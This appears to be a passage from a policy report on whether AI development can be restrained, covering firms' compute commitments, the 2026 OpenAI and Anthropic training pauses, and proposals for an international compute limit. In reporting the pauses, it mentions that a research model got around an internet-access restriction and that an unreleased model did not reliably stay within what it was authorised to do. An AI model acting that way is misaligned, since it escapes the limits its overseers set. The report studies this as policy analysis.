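The conditions that seem to favor restraint in the five cases, such as few producers and a ready substitute, may only reflect chance, because the table gives six possible explanations for only five outcomes. If each explanation were a simple yes or no, and every answer were decided by a coin toss, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one row perfectly separated the cases where restraint lasted from the others.

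All five are also cases where somebody imposed restraint, so they cannot show how often the same conditions fail to produce it. Leaded petrol had one dominant supplier of its additive, and other ways of improving fuel were available. Workers who made the additive died of poisoning as early as 1924. Judging by these facts, leaded petrol looks about as easy to stop as CFCs, yet American regulators did not begin phasing it out until the 1970s. Adding Maas's 160 candidates would not solve this problem, because nobody knows how many technologies people seriously considered in all.

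Filling in the table also requires judgements that others might dispute. German nuclear power, for example, had little military value in itself, but its engineers had skills that a weapons programme could use. Maas says his own ratings of how strong each restraint was, and how well it applies to advanced AI, are subjective. The answer to "did it last?" also depends on the date. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban on supersonic flight over land, and a new supersonic airliner may enter service around 2029.

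The cases are good evidence that restraint is possible, even for expensive and established systems, but they can't be used to calculate how likely it is for the next technology. Maas says that several features that helped in the past are weaker or absent in AI. Some abandoned projects needed many more years of work before they would have earned anything, and others were controlled by a single institution that could cancel them. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

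The dangers of AI may also grow differently from those of nuclear power. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces about half as much waste, but AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint as patchy as the world's restraint of nuclear power would not be enough.

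## How much AI development is already committed

Maas noted that some abandoned projects had been years away from earning anything. AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and they have signed contracts for far more computing power than they use. This makes AI harder to slow down, but how much harder depends partly on whether companies have already spent the money, promised it in a contract or only forecast spending it.

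### Spending, contracts and forecasts

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) own many of the data centres that run AI. They spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Some of this has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, only about $51 billion went to its cloud-computing business.

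In the year to September 2026, these four companies had $62 billion left after paying for their buildings and machines, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and they have been borrowing more. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Debt gives a manager a stronger reason to protect every source of income, because there is interest to pay. It does not make a project more worthwhile, since the company must repay the loan whether it builds or stops. Lenders can also end an expansion by refusing to fund it. Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI, and *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) puts Oracle's debt at about $167 billion, including leases. In November, after raising $20 billion, Oracle said the OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026,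 *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). On 4 December, Oracle's shares fell 9.4% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below plan.

AI developers mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI has promised its suppliers more than $730 billion, including about $300 billion for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft, though many of these amounts are upper limits. Anthropic had committed nearly $900 billion by November, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Only a small part of that is due soon. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports more than $70 billion due over the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045.

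Anthropic can leave some of its contracts much more easily than others. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for capacity, whether or not it uses it, but only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It also cannot cancel about $161 billion of chip leases with Broadcom. But from early 2027 it can leave a contract worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice. The industry analyst Nick Patience says it may also end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller supplier that missed a deadline for leasing a building. Anthropic has warned investors that some suppliers rely on outside financing and may deliver late, charge more or deliver nothing if they lose it.

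AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) covers the whole industry and lists Anthropic as the only buyer with contracts marked as non-cancelable. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI could leave its contracts more easily, because OpenAI has not published a prospectus and most of its terms are secret. AIStockWire is an investor site that counts upper limits at face value, so its $1.57 trillion total is best treated as a rough maximum.

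A spending forecast doesn't commit a company to spend the money. In August, Colette Kress of the chipmaker Nvidia predicted that the five largest cloud companies would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. Nvidia sells many of the chips these companies would buy, so it has an interest in people believing the forecast. Bank of America's estimate is lower, at up to $1.16 trillion.

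| Status | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | Capital projects of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, January–September 2026 | Over $515 billion |
| Contracted, and payable even without use | Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | At least $276 billion |
| Contracted, mostly on undisclosed terms | OpenAI's computing contracts | Up to about $730 billion |
| Forecast | Capital projects of the five largest cloud companies in 2027 | About $1.3 trillion |

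Adding these figures together would count some money more than once. For example, Anthropic's payments to Google for computing help fund data centres already included in Google's capital spending.

### What owners could get back

As in the power-plant example, objections need to be stronger only to the extent that owners cannot recover this spending. For AI, how much they can recover depends largely on how long the chips keep their value. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Microsoft now puts about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

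If servers lose their value evenly over six years, a company must replace about a sixth of them every year to maintain its computing power. A coal plant can run for 40 years after its owner pays for it, but an AI data centre needs new spending within a few years, and each time its owner can decide to stop.

The market value of old chips may fall faster or slower than this. Microsoft is giving up computing capacity it has leased from Oracle since 2023, partly because the older Nvidia chips no longer meet its technical requirements, according to Denar's *Microsoft му врти грб на Oracle*. But Oracle says customers have renewed contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price. Oracle has an interest in reporting such renewals, and it may have had few of them. If such increases are typical, they probably reflect a shortage of computing power and could reverse once supply catches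 up.

Lenders seem unwilling to rely on resale values alone. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, investment firms were arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1*, from Augment, reports that Broadcom was to guarantee some of the chips' later value for the safest part of the debt. Lenders would have less need for a guarantee if they were sure the chips would hold their value. Augment is a vendor's site, and it could not confirm that the deal had closed.

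How much an owner can recover also depends on who else stops. Suppose a developer has chips that cost $10 billion. If it alone stops training new models, rivals short of computing power might buy the chips for $8 billion, so it loses only $2 billion. If a law stops every developer from training, the chips might sell for $3 billion, and it loses $7 billion. A company loses less by stopping alone, but its rivals will then use its chips to carry on. A general limit would slow development far more, but every owner would lose more and have more reason to object, unless they could use the chips to run existing models.

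Buildings and grid connections have more uses than chips do. IREN began by mining bitcoin and now rents out AI computing, and its sites and power connections were useful for both. A data centre full of AI chips could also switch to ordinary cloud services, though its owner might never recover the cost of cooling equipment designed for much hotter machines. After the telecoms crash of 2001, companies bought unused fibre-optic cable very cheaply and later filled it with internet traffic, but this did not help the investors who had paid to lay it.

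Gui and Dai cite reports of utilities restarting closed fossil-fuel plants and ordering new gas plants to supply data centres. If the data centres later close, the plants can sell to other customers, so their committed emissions depend on who else wants the electricity. Who pays for grid connections could also affect restraint later. If households pay for a new power line through their bills, a regulator who wants to keep bills down has a reason to keep the data centre open. That reason is much weaker if the developer has paid for the line. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). In June the American energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting such large users.

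### Changing suppliers and giving up AI

Customers do not seem to be strongly tied to one AI developer. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but grew by only 47% in the third. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this was partly because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI had released an impressive one. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and Anthropic was short of computing power, so the slowdown can't all be due to customers leaving. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

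Prices are also falling. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so customers have another alternative if a supplier raises its prices. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model that roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a customer can change models without rewriting all its software. The shared format works like the converters in Arthur's model.

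Anthropic is trying to get customers to commit for longer by offering discounts on multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. At the end of June, customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic itself had committed to buy at least $265.6 billion from its suppliers, about 25 times as much.

A customer who can easily replace Claude with a rival may still find it hard to work without any AI. The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year grew from just over 1,500 to 11,900 in the nine months to the end of September. In a November survey that Patience reports, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. These figures are evidence that companies have built AI into work that matters to them, although a delay is much less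 serious than being unable to do the work.

Software companies probably depend on AI more than most. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes a study in which 82% of professional developers said they were spending less time writing code. In another, researchers examined 304,362 changes that AI tools had made to public software projects. About a quarter of the problems these changes introduced were still there in the latest version. Code written with AI keeps running if the AI is withdrawn, but someone has to maintain it. Engineers who did not write the code, and have had less practice at writing code, may want AI to help maintain it.

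Schieferdecker calls the more specific kind of dependence "software production lock-in". A company that writes its instructions, tests and background documents for one developer's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) would have to redo much of that work to switch to another developer's. She bases the idea partly on research into cloud computing, where incompatible interfaces made switching expensive, and has no direct measurements for AI agents. Switching may also be getting easier, since agents can help rewrite the instructions.

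For restraint, dependence on AI in general matters more than dependence on a particular model. A regulator could withdraw one dangerous model without much disruption if customers could replace it within days, but withdrawing all models would be far more disruptive. However, a company that depends on today's models does not need better ones next year to keep working, so this dependence mainly makes it harder to shut down existing models.

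### The hardware and software lotteries

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example was the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. By the 1980s researchers knew how to train networks with several layers, but ordinary processors did the calculations slowly, and most researchers in the field worked on other methods. Neural networks require many simple multiplications that can be done at the same time, and graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be good at this. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team trained a network of about the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

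Chipmakers then began designing chips for neural networks, which made the networks cheaper to train and encouraged more people to work on them. A researcher with a very different idea now has to compete with methods that can use hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of suitable hardware. Her idea may look worse in a test simply because it runs badly on those chips. The chips are a specialised complementary investment, and they influence the direction of AI research more than the total amount of it.

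Schieferdecker argues that software practice now has a similar effect, which she calls the "software engineering lottery". An agent can safely change a program if the company has clear specifications and automated tests that catch mistakes. Companies that already have these can use agents widely, so developers improve the agents that work well there. Other companies then write specifications and tests to suit the agents, and the next generation of agents becomes more useful to them. Her argument is plausible, but she describes how the process could work and doesn't measure it. Good tests are also useful to human programmers and rival agents, so they commit a company to less than specialised chips do.

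Companies may make these investments before they know what they will gain. In one experiment that Schieferdecker cites, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, but afterwards thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. The researchers warned against applying the result to all software work, and the tools have improved a lot since. But a manager who relied on the developers' impressions would have bought more of the tools that were slowing them down.

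Disappointing early results can also understate the benefit of AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend money on training and reorganisation and gain from it only later. Suppose a company spends £10 million on retraining its staff this year and will save £4 million a year from next year. After one year the project looks like a failure, but giving up would be a mistake because all the savings are still to come. The company can make those savings with the models it has now. If many companies are at this stage, they could still gain a lot from AI during a pause in developing better models.

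### Commitments that need better models

Most of Anthropic's computing goes to development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and at least two-thirds to training, research and internal use. (Kahn's figure for research and development computing alone is $9.7 billion, more than the whole bill, so it probably includes other costs.) Anthropic treats its computing power as a single resource that it can move between these uses, so it could stop training tomorrow and use the same chips to serve more customers. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 while still selling its existing models.

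The larger contracts that are about to begin are harder to justify without growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's biggest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. About $37 billion of this is for the SpaceXAI contract, which Anthropic can soon cancel. The other four contracts are firmer and will cost about $66 billion a year. In October, customers were paying Anthropic at a rate of $81 billion a year. If marketing and partners' fees took 19% of that, as in the first half of the year, about $66 billion would be left. That would just about cover the four firmer contracts, with nothing left for Anthropic's staff or its other contracts.

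Anthropic would also have far more computing capacity than its current customers need. Serving them cost about 15% of revenue in the first half of the year, so sales of $81 billion would require about $12 billion of computing, leaving $54 billion a year for other uses. Anthropic says demand exceeds its current capacity, and lower prices would bring in more customers, so existing models could use some of that, though nobody outside the company can tell how much. Paying for the rest makes sense only if Anthropic expects to keep training new models or to have much better ones to sell.

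OpenAI seems to depend more heavily on growth. Its Oracle contract is worth about $60 billion a year for roughly five years from 2027. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI's entire revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, although Axios had reported a rate near $70 billion in September. On either figure, OpenAI could not pay Oracle and its other suppliers in full without earning much more or raising more money. This gives it a strong reason to build better models if it believes they will bring in customers. But if growth stays weak, OpenAI could have to negotiate smaller contracts, and its suppliers would then build less.

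Some investments depend on making models cheaper to run rather than more capable. Meta told investors that its Muse models are expensive to run, but that it expects to make them more than ten times as efficient within a year, which would make them profitable at a larger scale. A regulator could allow this work while limiting the capabilities of new models. But efficiency gains can also lead to more capable models, because a developer that learns to run a model for a tenth of the cost can often afford to run a larger one.

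A company's need for better models also depends on its rivals. If Anthropic alone stopped improving Claude, its customers could move to OpenAI, and the third quarter suggests some would. They would have no better model to move to if every developer stopped. Much of what looks like momentum from one company's commitments is therefore competition of the kind Dafoe describes. Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with this. In thezvi's reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and it will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

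### Whether AI can still be steered

Many economists and historians think AI is young enough for governments to influence its direction. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, points out that steam power added little to British productivity before 1830, because companies first had to reorganise their work around it. He thinks AI is at a similarly early stage in practical use, and that governments now have policies for guiding technology that they didn't have in the nineteenth century. Schieferdecker recommends that Europe support open tools and alternative kinds of agent now, while standards are unsettled.

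Others worry that AI is already becoming part of systems that people cannot easily change. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that when companies and governments build AI into farming, energy and other infrastructure, they can create path dependence and possibly irreversible environmental harm. Their evidence comes from a review of other people's research and six interviews, so it is better at showing how this could happen than how often it does. They also recommend that governments require risk assessments before developers release models or begin large-scale infrastructure expansion, which suggests they think some of the harm can still be prevented.

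Glickman, Kak and Myers West describe a political obstacle to restraint. AI companies say they must expand without limit to build human-level AI before China does, which makes any restraint look like a threat to national security. This argument could block a law even if all the chips were easy to resell. It could also quickly stop persuading people if the US and Chinese governments reached an agreement, though the data centres would remain.

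The financial figures support Kishtainy's view more than the size of the totals suggests. Most of the contracted money is not yet due, most of the equipment will wear out within about six years, and nobody has paid for the expansion forecast for 2027. Anthropic also has money to absorb a loss. By thezvi's account, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that the sale had closed at $83 a share, raising about $92 billion more before fees. The new shareholders will want growth but cannot outvote the co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders would be in a stronger position than most chief executives if they decided to slow down.

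Limiting new training is becoming more expensive, however. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $70 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. A government that waits a year to impose a limit will face companies that own hundreds of billions of dollars' more equipment and have many more customers relying on it. The government could reduce the companies' losses by letting them run existing models on that equipment, and by announcing the limit before they order the next generation of chips.

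## Attempts to restrain AI development from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, when companies had committed far less money to AI than they later would, an open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, about a week earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the letter, and more than 30,000 people signed it. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause. None of the leading laboratories agreed to pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

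Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. The company was still adding to GPT-4, so this was not the pause the letter had asked for, but outsiders could easily have mistaken it for one. Companies do not train their largest models continuously, so anyone checking a pause has to know what the company would otherwise have been doing.

### Anthropic's conditional pledge

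In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The news sites Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A company that has pledged to pause only if it is well ahead of its competitors is least likely to pause when competition is closest. If three companies are within a month of each other, and each will pause only with a six-month lead, none of them will pause, however dangerous their models are.

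*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why promises about powerful AI are hard to believe. The paper discusses an American promise not to use AI to threaten the survival of other countries, but the two problems it describes apply to companies too. One is that the gain from breaking a promise may exceed the loss. For example, losing $5 billion in customers and staff would deter a company from breaking its pledge if training the next model early would earn $2 billion, but not if it would earn $50 billion, and the gain may grow as AI improves. The other problem is that the people who made the promise may leave or change their minds. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, so its pledge had little protection against either problem.

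### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies supported the idea of slowing AI development in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Starting in August, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work.

| Month | Company | What stopped | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests |
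| August | Anthropic | External tests of hacking ability, and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Other training |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Sales of existing models |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Smaller research projects and sales of existing models |

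OpenAI gave security as the reason for both of its training pauses. The first followed a serious incident in July involving AI agents it was testing. According to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, the company continued smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its new safeguards worked. It also expanded its monitoring, which continues after the pause. OpenAI expected this monitoring to need about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, or about a sixth of the combined total.

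The second pause began in September, after a research model got around a restriction on internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. However, Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that OpenAI decided not to resume the affected training run. The company now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it has not explained what improvements would lead it to restore access.

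OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The company told them it had fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore largely had to take OpenAI's word that the pause had achieved its purpose.

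The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This differed from a training pause because OpenAI had already built the model and gave up the chance to sell it.

Anthropic took its August measures after disclosing security incidents in its own tests. Its November delay was more ambitious. The company had planned to begin pretraining that month, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would wait until at least January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well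 its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports. But it had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only three weeks earlier.

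Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, the 46 weeks left in a year with a six-week stop would bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old pace. The actual loss should be less than six weeks of progress, because Amodei expects continuing research to make up part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

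Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains any model that "advances the frontier", before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. If a new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait loses about 2.8 days of progress. If it doubles the speed, the wait loses 14 days. The rule therefore becomes stricter as AI contributes more to its own development. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lose 12 to 18 days of progress if the new model made research 20% faster.

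Most of these measures would not count as restraint under Maas's definition, which requires a decision to hold off indefinitely. The clearest exception is the training run that OpenAI abandoned, and GPT-6.1 Astra may be another. The other measures were delays. Of the training pauses, only Anthropic's was still in force by early December.

### Calls for a slower pace

Each company could pause without permission, but a joint slowdown was harder to arrange. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them and to coordinate on the pace of development, and asked governments to cooperate internationally.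 The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but none agreed to a date or a limit that day.

Competition law was one obstacle, because rivals who agree to restrict what they produce may be forming an illegal cartel, even if their aim is safety. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that slowed every company would avoid this problem and also bind companies that did not want to slow down.

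The US government refused to provide such a law. By mid-September President Trump had rejected calls for guardrails on AI, and at the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee on each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. Better supervision might help a company find a reason to pause, but these measures do not themselves limit how fast anyone develops AI.

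American states can restrain parts of the AI industry without waiting for the federal government. Texas, for example, paused approvals of data centres in 2026. Such a pause can limit future computing power, but existing data centres keep running and developers can look for sites in other states.

In November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders made more detailed proposals. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. He also wanted it to limit recursive self-improvement and control the pace of development. Under his proposal, regulators would be able to block the training of a model as well as its sale. He opposed any federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules in most areas.

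OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, and companies could raise these limits as their safety methods improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4. But laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI also did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

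Critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to get them. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually win such favours slowly and in private, whereas the public is already debating AI and is mostly wary of it. Both may be partly right, since a costly test could save lives and still keep small companies out of the market.

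In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with much of what Amodei wants from Congress but objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence. Amodei's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use competition for staff and customers to spread them. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could do this from second place, without pushing its rivals to go faster.

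### Explanations for short pauses

Several explanations could account for why companies slowed some of their work but did not stop. If committed investment is the main obstacle to stopping, a company should keep its existing services running, pause only work that costs little to interrupt, and become less willing to pause as its commitments grow. Every company pause in 2026 left existing models on sale, as this explanation predicts. But OpenAI and Anthropic thought the danger came mainly from new models and from agents working inside the company, so they would have had good reason to keep selling existing models even if they had not invested in chips.

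The prediction about growing commitments did worse. Anthropic weakened its pledge in February but announced its longest delay in November, after it had signed much larger contracts and just sold shares to the public. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also counts against a simple sunk-cost account, because the company had already paid to train the model and selling it would have cost comparatively little more.

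Some financial pressures may have favoured a pause. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan. Chips freed from training can serve customers, so a pause may have cost less than usual. The shortage does not explain the timing of OpenAI's pause, however, which was triggered by a security incident. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down suits AI companies financially because each generation of models costs much more than the last.

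Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, so investors did not panic. But the rise does not show that investors wanted a slowdown, because a broker recommended the shares the same day and they also joined a major stock index. A longer pause would better test how investors react to a slowdown. Amodei regards money as an obstacle to restraint. Quartz reports that in a January 2026 essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

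Companies under competitive pressure would be expected to make conditional promises, keep pauses short compared with their lead, and ask for rules that also bind rivals. The series fits all three expectations. Anthropic's revised policy refers directly to the company's lead, and Altman wanted other laboratories to join a pause. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over another American company, but much less of the six to 12 months by which Amodei says American models usually lead Chinese ones. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose out. But OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone, so competition seems to have limited the length of their pauses without preventing them.

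Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei and Altman about the need to slow down. Nvidia mainly supplies their companies rather than competing with them, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders. Huang's position is closer to what Hughes had in mind, because Nvidia's business depends on others continuing to expand the system.

A company might also continue because its leaders believe that AI will do a lot of good. Such leaders would continue even if every rival stopped and every supplier released the company from its contracts, and they would use pauses to make AI safer before resuming. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, and mentions scientific discovery and new treatments for disease. Both companies did treat their training pauses as time for repairs. But no company has yet had to decide what to do after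 all its rivals stopped, so the series does not show how much this belief matters apart from competition.

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These two claims need different evidence, as in the nanotechnology debate. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though Anthropic itself would decide whether that was the case.

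The 2023 letter stopped nothing, and the simplest explanation is that people doubted the harms. It warned mostly about systems that nobody had built, and people who are unsure whether a technology is dangerous can be expected to do little until they see damage, then do more. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's August measures all followed incidents. Anthropic's November delay fits this explanation less well because Amodei described it as a precaution, although he made the decision after a year of incidents across the industry.

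The 2023 letter also called for a six-month pause at every laboratory, which was much more than anyone asked for in 2026. No company that year announced in advance a training pause longer than about six weeks. Companies might have rejected a six-month pause in 2026 too, however many incidents they had seen. Better evidence of harm may therefore have made them willing to accept short pauses but not long ones.

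Visible incidents best explain when the pauses began, and competition best explains why they were short and why companies asked for common rules. Committed investment probably added to the pressure to resume, but these cases contain little direct evidence of how much. The cases are not independent, because two companies made nearly all the decisions within four months and each knew what the other was doing. Most of the reasons given for the decisions also come from the companies themselves. The leaders of both companies publicly accepted the moral objection that AI was dangerous enough to justify slowing down, but they continued to develop it.

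### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible now. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, published in August, that governments still have a chance to preserve that option but could lose it. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours halting the development of the most advanced AI. He wants governments to prepare so that they can restrain development later if they decide they must, but he does not ask them to order a halt immediately.

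Barnett considers a possible international agreement that would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Countries would gather large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, keep track of new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and check one another's compliance. People could still use existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. Training is easier to control than use because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a finished model can run on a few.

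He describes 15 ways in which such a plan could fail, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Evasion of chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI or more computing at the time of use | Training spread across many sites; failed limits on research | |
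| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and spread without people | | |
| Political support | | Social dependence and public support; changes in world politics | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

More efficient methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors cannot find groups of 100 or fewer. A developer could train the model undetected after a little over six years at the slower rate, or after about 20 months at the faster rate. Inspectors could look for smaller groups of chips, but that would be more expensive and intrusive.

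Deleting a dangerous model may not reassure anyone. Developers make many copies during training, and the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A government could destroy every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that none was left. By contrast, anyone could see that Germany's reactors had closed.

Barnett classes most of what Hughes called mass as political. He expects the obvious drawbacks of restraint to grow as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and people's daily lives, and he notes that investors are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. He rates this social dependence as difficult to reverse. Letting people keep the models they already use would reduce the drawbacks of restraint and make it more popular. His plan therefore relies on the difference between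 running existing models and developing AI further.

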